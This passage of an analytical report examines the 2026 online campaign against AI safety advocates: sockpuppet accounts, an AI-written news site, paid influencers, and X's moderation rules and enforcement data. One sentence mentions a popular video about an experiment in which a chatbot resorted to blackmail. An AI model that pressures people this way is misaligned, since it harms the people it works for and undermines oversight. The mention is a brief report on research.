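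Weeks of news coverage followed. Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk also supported finding ways to control the speed of AI development. Many legislators called for regulation.

Opponents responded almost immediately. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's statement that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism", and President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. On X, investors, political groups and commentators called the people who gave the warnings doomers, woke, or agents of effective altruism.

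Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, investigated whether the backlash was honest scepticism or a coordinated campaign. Using AI tools, Johnston searched X for keywords, collected over 10,000 posts and identified dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. Johnston then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack and counted how often each appeared per day. One line described effective altruism as a "doomer cult", and another tied AI safety to the "woke left". A third criticised METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A fourth held that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary, which is an ordinary policy argument rather than an attack on anyone.

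All nine had existed for a long time and rose sharply just after Coxon resigned. Johnston concluded that an overlapping network of accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political operatives had produced and spread much of the material.

| Participant | Known ties | Evidence of e/acc |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Super PAC with money from Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | One donor, Andreessen, has endorsed the movement |
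| Andreessen Horowitz | Venture capital firm that invests in AI | Its co-founder Andreessen has endorsed the movement |
| Alliance for the Future | Non-profit that opposes AI regulation | An ally on policy, with no known endorsement |
| Innovation Council Action | Directors from Sacks's firm | None |
| The White House | Government | None |
| The All-In podcast | Sacks is a co-host | None |
| Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams | No known industry ties | None |
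| Jim Stewartson | No known industry ties; a critic on the left | None |

Johnston grouped the participants by money and employment, not by ideology, and so did not count e/acc accounts. Only Andreessen clearly meets the definition of e/acc used so far, and Johnston names his firm, not his personal account. Johnston's analysis, the best-known study of the September backlash, therefore describes a campaign by lobbyists, officials and investors and gives no grounds for attributing it to e/acc.

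Stewartson does not fit neatly into a division between two camps. He dismissed the fears as industry hype, which is a complaint about AI companies, whereas most of the others were defending those companies from regulation.

### Problems with the sample

Johnston chose accounts because they were making these attacks in September, and then measured how often they made them. This method exaggerates the peak, because accounts chosen for their attacks in September will tend to show more attacks then than at other times. A fairer test would have chosen the accounts before 8 September, perhaps from everyone who had posted about AI regulation in the summer, and then followed them all, including those who said nothing.

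Searching by keyword also misses relevant posts. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied quarrels about AI on Reddit and considered selecting posts by keyword. In a trial, this would have kept fewer than a third of the posts they had sampled by hand from the most divided communities, so they collected everything instead. The figure may differ on X, where posts are shorter and have no community name to supply the context. A search probably misses abuse more often than argument, because a long argument about METR contains the word "METR", while a reply that consists of a clown picture contains no keyword. Johnston's collection therefore probably has too little plain abuse relative to argument.

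It also lacks a rough total of hostile posts, which is needed to say that insiders produced a large part of the backlash. Dozens of accounts produced ten thousand posts, but a thread with 173 million views could easily have attracted far more replies from unknown people.

The Midas Project has a stake in whether the industry was behind the backlash, because it had spent months before September investigating Leading the Future and such a finding would support that work. Johnston is fairly candid in conceding that many well-funded groups are trying to spread concern about AI risk and that any powerful interest group deserves suspicion. The analysis also names people who posted heavily but had no known ties, which suggests it was not dishonest.

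It establishes well that many of the prominent participants had a financial or political interest in the outcome, but it is less convincing that they acted by agreement. A super PAC that attacks regulation under its own name is openly doing what its donors pay for, and its staff would have done so that week whether or not the White House had contacted them. Some participants probably did talk to each other, since they work on the same campaigns, but the daily counts would look much the same either way.

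### The case against Coxon

Coxon's critics made their own accusation of coordination. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) wrote that he at first believed the story of a programmer alarmed by his own work. After looking into Coxon's past, he concluded that a "long-time AGI doomer" had joined the industry and chosen his moment to speak, with help from a network of effective altruists. He granted that Coxon's fear seemed heartfelt and his technical ability real.

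Coxon had insisted that he was not working with any outside organisation. On 24 September, Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said that DEY., a public relations firm with many AI safety clients, was booking his interviews. One source said the firm had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, to coincide with Coxon's announcement.

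A man whose post reaches 100 million people in a day needs help handling calls, so hiring a publicist the next morning would be unremarkable. But if the firm booked Soares before the post, it would have had to know what was coming, and that would count as coordination by the standard applied to the industry's accounts. The evidence for this is one anonymous source, which is weaker than the evidence against some of the industry's vendors but still enough to justify asking whether it happened.

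Neither claim explains the size of the response. Obsolete, a newsletter that harshly criticizes the AI industry's lobbying, pointed out that the industry would have a much better image if a paid campaign could get over 100 million views in a day. A publicist can arrange a week of interviews but cannot make people share a thread that widely.

The complaint that Coxon misdescribed his help, if true, is fair criticism of a public figure. The suggestion that his warning was therefore false does not follow. A person can believe for years that AI is dangerous, take a job at an AI company, resign on a well-chosen day and still be right about the danger. But Coxon had long held his view, so Goertzel was justified in correcting the popular story that an ordinary engineer changed his mind because of something he saw at work.

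None of this amounts to massed abuse of Coxon, though with so many readers he almost certainly received some abuse. Johnston's nine lines were mostly about movements, organisations and laws, and the daily counts combine posts aimed at Coxon with posts about everyone else. Goertzel objects to the doomers' account of AGI, and Pirate Wires objects to undisclosed publicity. Neither article is evidence about e/acc.

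### The case against METR

Critics attacked METR because they thought it was the evaluator Amodei had in mind when he proposed that outside evaluators assess AI companies' models. His proposal made METR, an organisation known mainly to specialists, politically important within days.

On 14 September the commentator Bass (2026) announced on X that he had audited Anthropic's finances and wanted Congress to investigate. He argued that METR cannot judge Anthropic's models independently because METR's funders lose if Anthropic fails. According to Bass, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz put his Anthropic shares into the Good Ventures Foundation, which funds most of the AI safety world, including organisations that fund METR. Bass said the shares were worth $500 million early in 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. He added that the same money supports the Tarbell Center, which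 he said places alarming articles about AI in the press, and that it therefore pays for both the fear of AI and the proposed remedy.

Part of this is a serious point. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and an auditor whose funders own shares in the company it audits has a conflict of interest it should disclose and manage. Anyone who thought Dan Hendrycks's small stake in Gray Swan was worth asking about should think the same of this.

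Bass then went beyond his evidence when he wrote, "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll." He had only described a foundation that owns shares and gives money to groups that fund METR. An ordinary reader would take his claim to mean that Anthropic pays METR to evaluate it. On the scale from criticism to threats, this is a smear, although its target is an organisation.

Bass's claim that the whole network depends on Anthropic also fits poorly with the network's history. Donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI safety over the preceding decade, mostly before these shares were worth much. Some of the incentives he describes also conflict. He thinks fear advertises Anthropic's products, but a damning report on one of its models would hardly help sell it.

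A week later Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) attacked METR on different grounds. The foundation campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry, meaning the researchers and officials who worked on disinformation when social media companies removed more posts. It argued that AI safety was growing in the same way, with supposedly neutral experts using government ties and media pressure to become a technology's overseers. It objected that METR works with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its money from the federal government, and that METR's chief executive has supported open borders.

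People who distrusted the old content moderators can fairly ask who should have the power to inspect AI companies. But an opinion on immigration has no bearing on whether a test of an AI model is sound, and the only obvious reason to mention open borders is to make conservative readers dislike the person who runs the tests.

Bass complained about money and the foundation complained about censorship, and their complaints share no distinctive wording. They chose the same target within the same two weeks, but Amodei's proposal is enough to explain that. Neither shows an e/acc label or a public endorsement of the movement.

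### Sockpuppets and the vendor who ran them

The evidence of paid deception is much stronger for an episode three months earlier. In June 2026, Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers, and The Midas Project connected two anonymous X accounts to Build American AI, a non-profit funded by Leading the Future. The accounts, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer", were on opposite sides of the argument.

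The accounts mocked critics of the industry. According to The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*, their material included memes that used pictures of people with Down syndrome as punchlines, and personal attacks on legislators and campaigners.

The second account pretended to be an AI safety supporter. In posts that Obsolete lists, it called people who like AI "assimilated", predicted an apocalypse within 12 months and boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to clog their data centres' cooling. One post showed an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911".

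Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that, days after the exposure, Build American AI admitted that one of its outside vendors was behind multiple anonymous accounts. An admission by the organisation that paid the vendor is stronger evidence than any pattern in wording or timing. It establishes that the accounts were sockpuppets run by a contractor to a political group, but not whether anyone at Build American AI ordered, approved or read the posts.

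The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies, calls the material "false-flag calls for violence". That description is a little too strong for the posts anyone has described. The rifle is menacing, but the dryer lint is a joke, and much of the account reads like a parody of a doomer. Some readers would have recognised the parody, but others would have come away thinking that people who worry about AI talk about guns.

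The accounts seem to have reached hardly anyone through ordinary sharing. The Tech Oversight Project says that people close to the super PAC Leading the Future amplified the accounts far more than anyone else, accounting for almost all of their amplification. It names Josh Vlasto, who helps run the super PAC, and OpenAI's Jason Kwon. If so, the operation with the clearest proof of payment may also have been among the least effective. Sharing a post does not show that Vlasto or Kwon knew who had written it, though Vlasto was better placed to know than most.

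OpenAI's role in the funding is disputed. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer in a text message that four entities funded his project and that OpenAI was "just one of them". Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI said that neither the company nor its president, Brockman, nor his wife had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it. The Brockmans did give $25 million to Leading the Future, and Leamer may have been referring loosely to Brockman's money. On 1 June, days before the admission, OpenAI had published standards in which it told political groups not to use astroturfing, a paid or organised campaign that passes for spontaneous opinion.

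Andreessen gave another $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that funded a non-profit, which hired a vendor. This is the closest known connection between an e/acc supporter and a paid sockpuppet. Donors to large political committees seldom choose the contractors, and there is no evidence that Andreessen knew about these accounts.

### A news site without reporters

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of the campaign group Encode, got an email from a reporter called Michael Chen. Chen wanted written answers for an article about a Tennessee AI bill on a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Calvin passed the email to Johnston, who could not find any such reporter.

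Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* describes what Johnston did next. The site had published 94 articles in less than four months, with no bylines or named editors. A program that detects machine-written text classified 69% of them as wholly AI-generated and 28% as partly so, leaving three that seemed to be written by a person. Such programs make mistakes, but the site's code also suggested the use of AI. It contained a form with a box for background information "for the AI to use" and a button for generating a draft. Records that the site left open to the public showed that an AI reviewer had marked 42 of the articles as needing revision, and that the operators had published them anyway. Publication typically came ten seconds after the last correction was settled.

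Some Acutus articles attacked critics of the AI industry, and Johnston found links between the site and Targeted Victory, a consulting firm central to the operation of the super PAC Leading the Future. The super PAC said that it had not known about the site, that a vendor had apparently used it without permission, and that it had ended the relationship. It thereby conceded that someone working for it had used the site. Acutus also published articles on pharmacies, nuclear power, franchising and cryptocurrency, so it looks more like a service for several clients than a site built to attack AI safety.

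The evidence leads to a political committee's contractor and doesn't show that any AI company ordered an article. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* went further and concluded that AI companies were using their own models to silence their critics. Calvin himself responded by exposing the site.

### Influencers paid by the click

Lorenz had discovered another Build American AI project when a marketing agency tried to recruit her. The agency offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. She reported the offer in WIRED in May 2026.

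In November, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* uncovered a much larger operation by following links. Influencers posted shortened links to articles. Before reaching the article, readers passed through an address that recorded the influencer and campaign behind each click, too quickly for them to notice. Many of the final addresses contained the tag "urban_legend", the name of a marketing company which, according to its terms, pays creators for clicks and similar results. WIRED had connected the company with the same kind of link in 2022.

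The investigation found more than 8,000 posts that used this route, most of them unrelated to AI. At least two dozen campaigns concerned AI, and over 80 influencers promoted them. Only one of the posts disclosed that it was an advertisement, and it named Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action. Model Republic published its data. It had no record of payment for each post, so it wrote that the influencers had "likely" been paid. Urban Legend declined to comment.

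These links are far better evidence of coordination than similar wording, because they show a shared click-tracking system run by a company that pays for clicks. They are less useful for identifying who was attacking AI safety. Some of the articles attacked "AI doomers", but the most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI were too woke, or that Nvidia should be free to sell chips to China. Three of the articles even argued for caution about AI. OpenAI's allies are unlikely to have paid for a campaign against it, so the clients probably had conflicting aims.

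The network of 400 sockpuppets raises the same difficulty. Its accounts attacked Amodei, and Anthropic's views on safety, but Model Republic found that they posted mainly about chip exports. They most often targeted Chris McGuire, a former national security official who wants tighter export controls. Dozens of accounts replied to him more than 100 times in a year. One told him, "You're incredibly loud but no substance!" Repeated abuse of one person by fake accounts is harassment on any sensible definition. The investigators traced the network to an Israeli influence business that claims to have closed, and some of the accounts also promoted one side in Sudan's civil war. Nvidia said it had tried and failed to find out who was behind the accounts. The operators appear to post whatever a client wants, which makes them very different from an ideological movement.

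Groups can also pay for supporters quite openly. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that Build American AI had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements to collect more than 500,000 sign-ups, or roughly a dollar each. The people who signed up were presumably real, and charities advertise for supporters too, but calling this support "grassroots" without mentioning the paid advertising was misleading.

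### Blame after the attack on Altman's home

In April 2026, Garry Tan, Chris Lehane and Sriram Krishnan all blamed AI safety rhetoric within days of the Molotov cocktail attack on Altman's house. The attack itself is enough to explain the timing, and nobody has produced evidence that they agreed on what to say.

They could point to a Substack account in the suspect's name that had posted about the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

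But the "John Doomer" account had posted its picture of an assault rifle two weeks before the attack. According to Obsolete, people associated with Leading the Future were among those who blamed inflammatory language for the violence. At the time, a vendor working for the group's sister organisation was writing such language in the voice of a doomer. Nothing suggests that the suspect ever saw the account, or that those who blamed the doomers knew of it. Still, anyone who collected violent posts by AI safety supporters that spring could have included one by a contractor for the other side. A collection of abusive posts by supposed accelerationists could likewise include some written by their opponents.

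### Publicity paid for by AI safety groups

Critics, including Sacks, who speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", say that AI safety groups do what they accuse the industry of doing. The groups do spend a good deal on publicity. ControlAI, a British non-profit, paid for a YouTube collaboration that got 1.6 million views and sponsored a SciShow episode that got 1.8 million. The videos on its own channel had received about 8,000 views in total over two years. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to make videos and similar material about AI safety and plans to spend $100,000 a month. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required participating creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society.

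Some of the results are as unsubtle as the industry's. One YouTuber told the fellows that his video about an experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in the research paper. The video then reached 10 million views.

These are good reasons to be as suspicious of a surge in videos about extinction as of a surge in posts about woke AI, but they do not make the two sides' methods equal. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute discussed their spending with The Philadelphia Inquirer by name, and Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, said publicly that he leans towards thinking it's silly to expect AI to kill everyone. Nobody has shown that a safety group hired people to invent opponents, and viewers who know that ControlAI paid for a video can discount it. Viewers of a fellow's ordinary post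 might not know about the 60% rule, and the safety groups would have a stronger case against the industry if every such post mentioned it.

Fake accounts have also turned up among opponents of AI, although the safety groups had nothing to do with them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described accounts, probably Chinese, that used ChatGPT to prepare covert messages against American data centres. OpenAI has an obvious interest in making that opposition look foreign, but DiResta notes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that X separately took down 200 fake accounts posting about AI and energy.

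### Toxicity among AI's supporters and opponents on Reddit

People who dislike AI can be as rude as the people who mock them. Zhang and colleagues collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities between November 2022 and June 2026. Four were general AI forums, and the other 21 existed to oppose AI, defend it or argue about it. The researchers counted a post as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. Strong criticism of a company counted only if it became insulting. Three of the researchers labelled 766 posts by hand and used the labels to check a language model that classified the rest.

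In the 21 divided communities, 30.0% of posts were toxic, compared with 4.4% in the general ones. About two-thirds of toxic posts in the general communities attacked AI systems and companies, while about two-thirds of those in the communities that defend AI attacked people who oppose it. This focus on opponents is what one would expect given e/acc's mockery of doomers.

The 30% figure does not show which side is worse. After the researchers removed deleted and very short posts, 41,447 of the 64,776 posts from the divided communities, or 64%, came from forums opposed to AI. Most of those forums are about art and low-quality AI content. Their members are angry about lost work and copied drawings, which is a different dispute from the one over testing models for safety before release. Only one forum, AIDangers, has a name that suggests a focus on AI safety, and it supplied about 2% of the posts.

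The study suggests that a forum's purpose matters a great deal. Communities that people join to fight about AI were nearly seven times as toxic as those they join to talk about it, and both sides used Reddit's reporting and voting tools against each other. This behavior can be explained without assuming that anyone was paid. However, the study did not count comments, which is where pile-ons happen, so a polite post that received 200 insults would be recorded only as a polite post.

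## What X's rules and records show about the platform's response

X holds evidence about pile-ons that outside investigators cannot collect, such as the reports targets file and the posts it has removed. It publishes its rules and some totals of how often it enforces them, but very little of this evidence.

### What the rules forbid

Under X's *Abuse and Harassment* (2024), users may not target others with abuse or encourage anyone else to do so. X defines targeted harassment as "malicious, unreciprocated targeting" of a person, particularly to humiliate or degrade them. Examples include sending someone many posts in a short time, continually posting malicious replies, and tagging a person in malicious content. X also acts against insults and profanity aimed at others, but says it will not do so every time. It exempts criticism of "institutions, practices and ideas".

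Most of X's abuse rules concern what a single account does. X has clear grounds to act against one person who insults a researcher 200 times, but if 200 people each post one mild insult, it may well take no action against any of them. A pile-on can therefore happen without anyone clearly breaking a rule. A strict moderator could still treat each reply as malicious content that tags its target, so the outcome is hard to predict.

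X's ban on incitement covers "behavior that encourages others to harass" someone. X's examples are calls to target someone and behaviour that urges offline action, and a sarcastic quote post contains neither. A broad reading could still cover repeated quote posts about the same researcher from a large account whose owner knows that followers will harass that person. X would have to infer the encouragement from the pattern of posts, and the owner could answer that they were criticising a public statement.

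None of these rules bans false statements about a person as such. X's *Private Content* (2024) lists "gossip, rumors, accusations, and allegations" among the kinds of information users may share. X's *Authenticity* (2025) prohibits doctored media and media presented with misquotations, if they could cause widespread confusion on public issues or serious harm. This rule would probably cover a faked video of Helen Toner admitting to spying, but not Beff Jezos's written accusation that Connor Leahy had called for violence.

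The rule against doxxing is firmer. Users may not post someone's home address, private phone number or identity documents without permission, or reveal who is behind an anonymous account. They may repeat information that is already public if they do so without abuse, though X may still remove a home address that is public elsewhere. X does not otherwise treat names and employers as private, so the rule gives pseudonymous e/acc accounts a protection that researchers who post under their own names cannot use. This version of the rule dates from March 2024, three months after Forbes named Guillaume Verdon.

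X also forbids explicitly threatening, inciting, glorifying or expressing a desire for violence. A message telling a researcher to expect a visit is harder to judge because the threat is only implied.

X's authenticity rule allows users to coordinate "authentically" to support or oppose a cause, so real accelerationists who agree in a group chat to criticise a bill break no rule. Users may also use pseudonyms and run up to ten accounts for different purposes. They may not post nearly identical material from several accounts, send unsolicited replies in bulk, pay for likes or reposts, or use an invented identity to deceive people. The contractor who posed as an AI safety supporter called "John Doomer" seems to have broken the ban on deceptive identities, regardless of what the account posted.

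| Conduct | X's rule | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism of a researcher's ideas | Exempt from the abuse rule | Allowed |
| One mocking reply | Insults | Usually allowed |
| One mocking reply from each of 200 people | Abuse, judged mostly account by account | No clear breach |
| 200 insulting replies from one account | Targeted harassment | Breach |
| A call for followers to abuse a researcher | Incitement | Breach |
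| A false written accusation | No direct rule | Usually allowed |
| Publication of a home address | Private information | Breach |
| An explicit threat of violence | Violent content | Breach |
| The same attack posted from several accounts run by one person | Authenticity | Breach |

### What a target can do

X generally expects people to deal with unpleasant replies themselves. In *About offensive content*, X says it does not "intervene in disputes between users", except in cases of targeted abuse. In *About online abuse*, it recommends blocking an account that persists and says that abusive accounts often lose interest when they get no response. This advice is sensible for dealing with one persistent account, but it doesn't help much against 200 strangers who each post once, because most of them have lost interest before the target can block them.

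X also weakened blocking in November 2024. Until then, a blocked account could not see the posts of the person who had blocked it. Now it can read them if they are public, but it still cannot reply to them, like them or repost them. X argued that people had been using blocks to hide harmful posts about those they had blocked. The change makes it easier for a blocked person to keep watching a target and share screenshots. Determined people could already get around a block by opening a second account, but the old block still helped in a pile-on, where most participants are only mildly interested and less likely to take the trouble. A target can shut out strangers completely by making the account private, but then only approved followers can read the target's posts.

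Muting an account hides its posts from the user who mutes it, without notifying the account's owner, but everyone else can still see the abuse. Users can also limit who may reply to a post, for example to people they follow. When Twitter introduced this limit in 2020, people who could not reply could still quote the post, and many pile-ons begin with quote posts.

Community Notes can correct a smear. X displays a note only if enough raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This keeps one side from controlling the system, but it can delay a note when the two sides disagree about the facts. Notes don't help against posts that make no factual claim, such as a clown picture.

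Anyone can report abuse, though X sometimes needs to hear from the target before it acts. Attackers can also misuse the reporting system. X bans organised false reports, and its *Global Transparency Report H2 2024* attributes a rise in reports of child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity to malicious reporting.

### How ranking and payments can reward hostility

Code that Twitter published in 2023 showed how its "For You" feed ranked posts. For each reader, a model estimated the probability of various reactions to a post. The system multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the results. The weight was 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 13.5 for a reply and −369 for a report.

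Take a calm post that a reader has a 10% chance of liking and a 0.2% chance of answering, and a sneering one with a 4% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply. With these invented probabilities, their scores are

0.10 × 0.5 + 0.002 × 13.5 = 0.077 and 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 13.5 = 0.29.

The sneering post scores almost four times as high, although fewer people like it. This can happen without the system favouring hostility, because it counts furious and friendly replies equally.

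If the reader also had a 0.1% chance of reporting the sneering post, the penalty for reports would lower its score by 0.369, making it negative. But the model estimated this chance separately for each reader, and people who already despise "doomers" seldom report jokes about them, so the post could still score well among the readers most likely to join the pile-on.

X has since rebuilt the system, so these weights illustrate the mechanism but don't describe the current feed. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the company published more of the code that affects visibility, along with a tool that shows people any labels limiting the reach of their own accounts or posts. The tool could show an e/acc poster that X had restricted a post, but it is not designed to notify the person the post attacked. In January 2026 the European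 Commission extended an investigation of X's recommender systems that it had opened in 2023, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*.

Money may add to the incentive. In July 2023 X began paying popular accounts a share of the ad revenue from replies to their posts. In late 2024 it switched to payments based on engagement from paying subscribers. Under either scheme, angry replies can earn an account as much as grateful ones, so an account can make money by starting fights. No evidence shows that any e/acc account attacked a researcher for money. Verdon has described his own motive as influence, and his joke account had been posting for more than a year before the payments began.

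### What studies of the feed have measured

The best audit of Twitter's ranking is *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* by Milli and colleagues (2025). In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and compared the posts the algorithm chose for each user with the newest posts from the accounts that user followed. Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of the newest political posts, and 46% were hostile to a political opponent, compared with 38%. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose for them.

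This is good evidence that ranking by engagement promoted hostility, but it covers what readers saw in their feeds, not the replies anyone received. Most of the political content concerned ordinary disputes between American parties. The quarrel between e/acc and AI safety is also two-sided, and the algorithm probably treated it similarly, but nobody has tested this.

Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign. The extension moved posts expressing hostility to the other party, or support for undemocratic practices, up for some people and down for others. This shifted how warmly participants felt towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, a small effect but a fairly impressive one for ten days. The experiment did not measure whether people who saw more hostility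 went on to insult someone, which is what matters to the target of a pile-on.

*Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (Bose, 2026) summarises an experiment on the rival network Bluesky that had a similar result. Ranking by engagement amplified contentious political posts and increased moral outrage, while people with chronological feeds saw much less toxic material and enjoyed the platform just as much.

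Bose's own study is more directly about AI, but it is weaker. It compared the reach of ten accounts whose owners tend to be optimistic about AI and work, including Garry Tan's, with that of ten accounts whose owners are more worried about jobs. In a sample of 96 posts, the optimists' posts scored 3.12 times as high on a measure combining likes, reposts and quotes. After Bose adjusted the scores for audience size, the ratio was still 2.69. The optimists' posts also received an average of 485 replies, compared with 21 for the others.

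That adjustment is much too gentle. The optimists had about 9.3 times as many followers on average, but Bose divided by the logarithm of the follower count, which differs by only about 16% between the two groups. Dividing by the number of followers itself would give roughly

3.12 ÷ 9.31 = 0.34,

so that the worried accounts did about three times as well per follower. Neither calculation isolates the effect of X's ranking, and a count of replies does not reveal whether they were friendly. At most, the study shows that prominent optimists about AI have very large audiences on X, which matters when one of them quotes a researcher with 2,000 followers.

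*X under Musk's Leadership* (Hickey et al., 2025) examined posts from the start of 2022 to June 2023 and found that the weekly rate of hate speech rose to about 50% above its level in the months before Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. The increase began shortly before the purchase, and the study did not attribute it to any particular policy. The study counted racist, homophobic and transphobic language, among other kinds of hate speech, but not insults such as "doomer" and "decel", so a researcher could suffer a severe pile-on that added nothing to the count. Still, the platform as a whole was becoming nastier during this period, which coincided with e/acc's first year.

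### X's enforcement figures

X received 69 million reports of abuse and harassment between July and December 2024, the half-year in which Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The figures for the three categories most relevant to a pile-on differ widely.

| Category | User reports | Accounts suspended | Posts removed or labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse and harassment | 69,006,045 | 937,892 | 1,489,317 |
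| Private content | 8,979,107 | 2,188 | 32,543 |
| Violent content | 23,961,009 | 89,866 | 1,835,973 |

X removed or labelled one post for about every 46 reports of abuse, and one for about every 276 reports of private content. A target cannot use these ratios to work out the chance that a particular complaint will succeed, because hundreds of people may report the same post, and many report things that break no rule, such as opinions they dislike. X also finds some posts without a report. In the violent content category, software alone removed 920,187 posts.

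X's enforcement against abuse fell during 2024. Its *Global Transparency Report H1 2024* lists 1,102,778 suspensions for abuse and 2,648,475 posts removed or labelled. In the second half of the year, those figures were 15% and 44% lower. User reports in all categories also fell by 19%, so part of the decline may reflect fewer complaints. X may also have become more lenient or changed how it labels posts, and the totals don't show how much each of these contributed. The figures are also two years old, and the European Commission's *DSA brings transparency* lists newer reports that X filed in Europe in February and August 2026.

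Dealing with abuse by real people takes human judgement. X combines abuse with hateful conduct when it reports who made each decision, and software made only 340 of the 940,218 suspensions in the two categories. By contrast, software made nearly all of the 336 million suspensions for spam and platform manipulation. X's *DSA Transparency Report*, which the company files under the EU's Digital Services Act, gives the number of people working in content moderation as 1,275, of whom 422 had been in the job for a year or less. If that team had handled every user report from the second half of 2024, each person would have had

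181,701,993 ÷ 1,275 ≈ 142,500 reports

in six months. No one could read that many carefully. The sum is rough, because the staffing figure may come from a different period and software sorts many of the reports, but it makes it unlikely that a moderator often has time to reconstruct a pile-on from 200 separate replies. The model that looks for abuse learns from violations X has caught before. A new in-joke about AI safety could easily escape it.

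Outside researchers have tested how X responds to worse material than these pile-ons. For *X’s Enforcement Gaps on Dehumanization and Threats of Violence Against Muslims* (2026), the Center for the Study of Organized Hate searched X for blunt phrases and reported 464 posts by American accounts. Of these, 160 called for burning mosques, 110 called for killing Muslims, and 194 described Muslims as vermin, a disease or something similar. The center concluded that X enforced its rules inconsistently.

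The posts had stayed up long enough for anyone to find them with X's own search, a serious failure given how crude they were. But the researchers could find only posts X had missed, so their sample can't be used to estimate what share of such posts X catches. The sample also consists of threats and dehumanising language against a religious group, not insults against AI researchers. If X misses explicit calls to kill people, which should be easier to detect, it probably misses many of those insults too.

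### Decisions in cases involving AI safety figures

None of the cases described so far includes a documented decision by X about a post attacking an AI safety figure, whether a notice that X removed the post or a reply telling the target that X found no violation. The closest case is the vanished account that Émile Torres remembers as a source of threats, but X may not have banned it, and Torres is not an AI safety figure.

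X may have taken action that the public record does not show. Its published totals do not identify targets or subjects, it normally handles reports privately, and some of its measures are hard to see from outside. X's *California Terms of Service Report H2 2024* divides posts and accounts into those that remain, those X restricts and those it removes. A restricted post may disappear from search results or move to the bottom of the replies while its link still works. Someone who follows an old link to an insult and finds it still there could reasonably think X had ignored the complaint, even if X had hidden the post from nearly everyone.

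It is equally possible that X received complaints and rejected them, or that most targets never complained. Targets could settle part of the question by publishing the posts they reported and the notices X sent them. Even ten such cases would show what the totals cannot, which is how moderators apply the insult rule to words like "doomer".

### The removals of foreign networks

X has been much more open about fake accounts from abroad. In August 2026 it announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Of these, 200 had posted in ways that could manipulate the debate over American AI and energy policy, according to *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (Nitzberg, 2026). The 200 accounts claimed that data centres were raising household electricity bills and straining the grid, and some used cartoons of operators getting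 rich while consumers paid. X called the underlying debate legitimate and suspended accounts for breaking its authenticity rule.

The 200 accounts made up 0.1% of the network, although headlines about a Chinese bot farm against data centres suggested that opposing data centres was its purpose. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* pointed out that X did not explain what the other accounts were doing, how many people the posts reached, who ran the network or how X had linked it to China. Outsiders therefore have to take the attribution largely on trust.

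In June, OpenAI had already banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably came from China. One, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", wrote comments and made images blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. OpenAI found no evidence that this campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. The other group, "Tech and Tariffs", criticised American tariffs, and its operators told ChatGPT to show only President Trump and leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping. This group was connected to a network that also seemed to be spreading a false story that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised.

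These campaigns opposed the building of AI infrastructure, so they were unrelated to e/acc and did not target AI safety figures. They are a useful comparison because X acted on who was behind the accounts. An American who posted the same cartoon about electricity bills would not have broken any rule, nor would an accelerationist who posted one rude reply under a long-standing pseudonym.

Later removals followed the same principle. In October 2026, before the midterm elections, X suspended 13,000 accounts allegedly linked to Iran, China and Russia (Sunil, 2026, *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*). A purge in July may have done more for people facing pile-ons, since it removed 42,000 chatbot accounts and was meant to reduce automated replies (The News International, 2026, *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users*). How much it helped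 AI safety figures depends on how many of the hostile replies they received were automated. X could estimate that number from its records but has not published an estimate.

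## Whether AI safety figures withdrew from public debate

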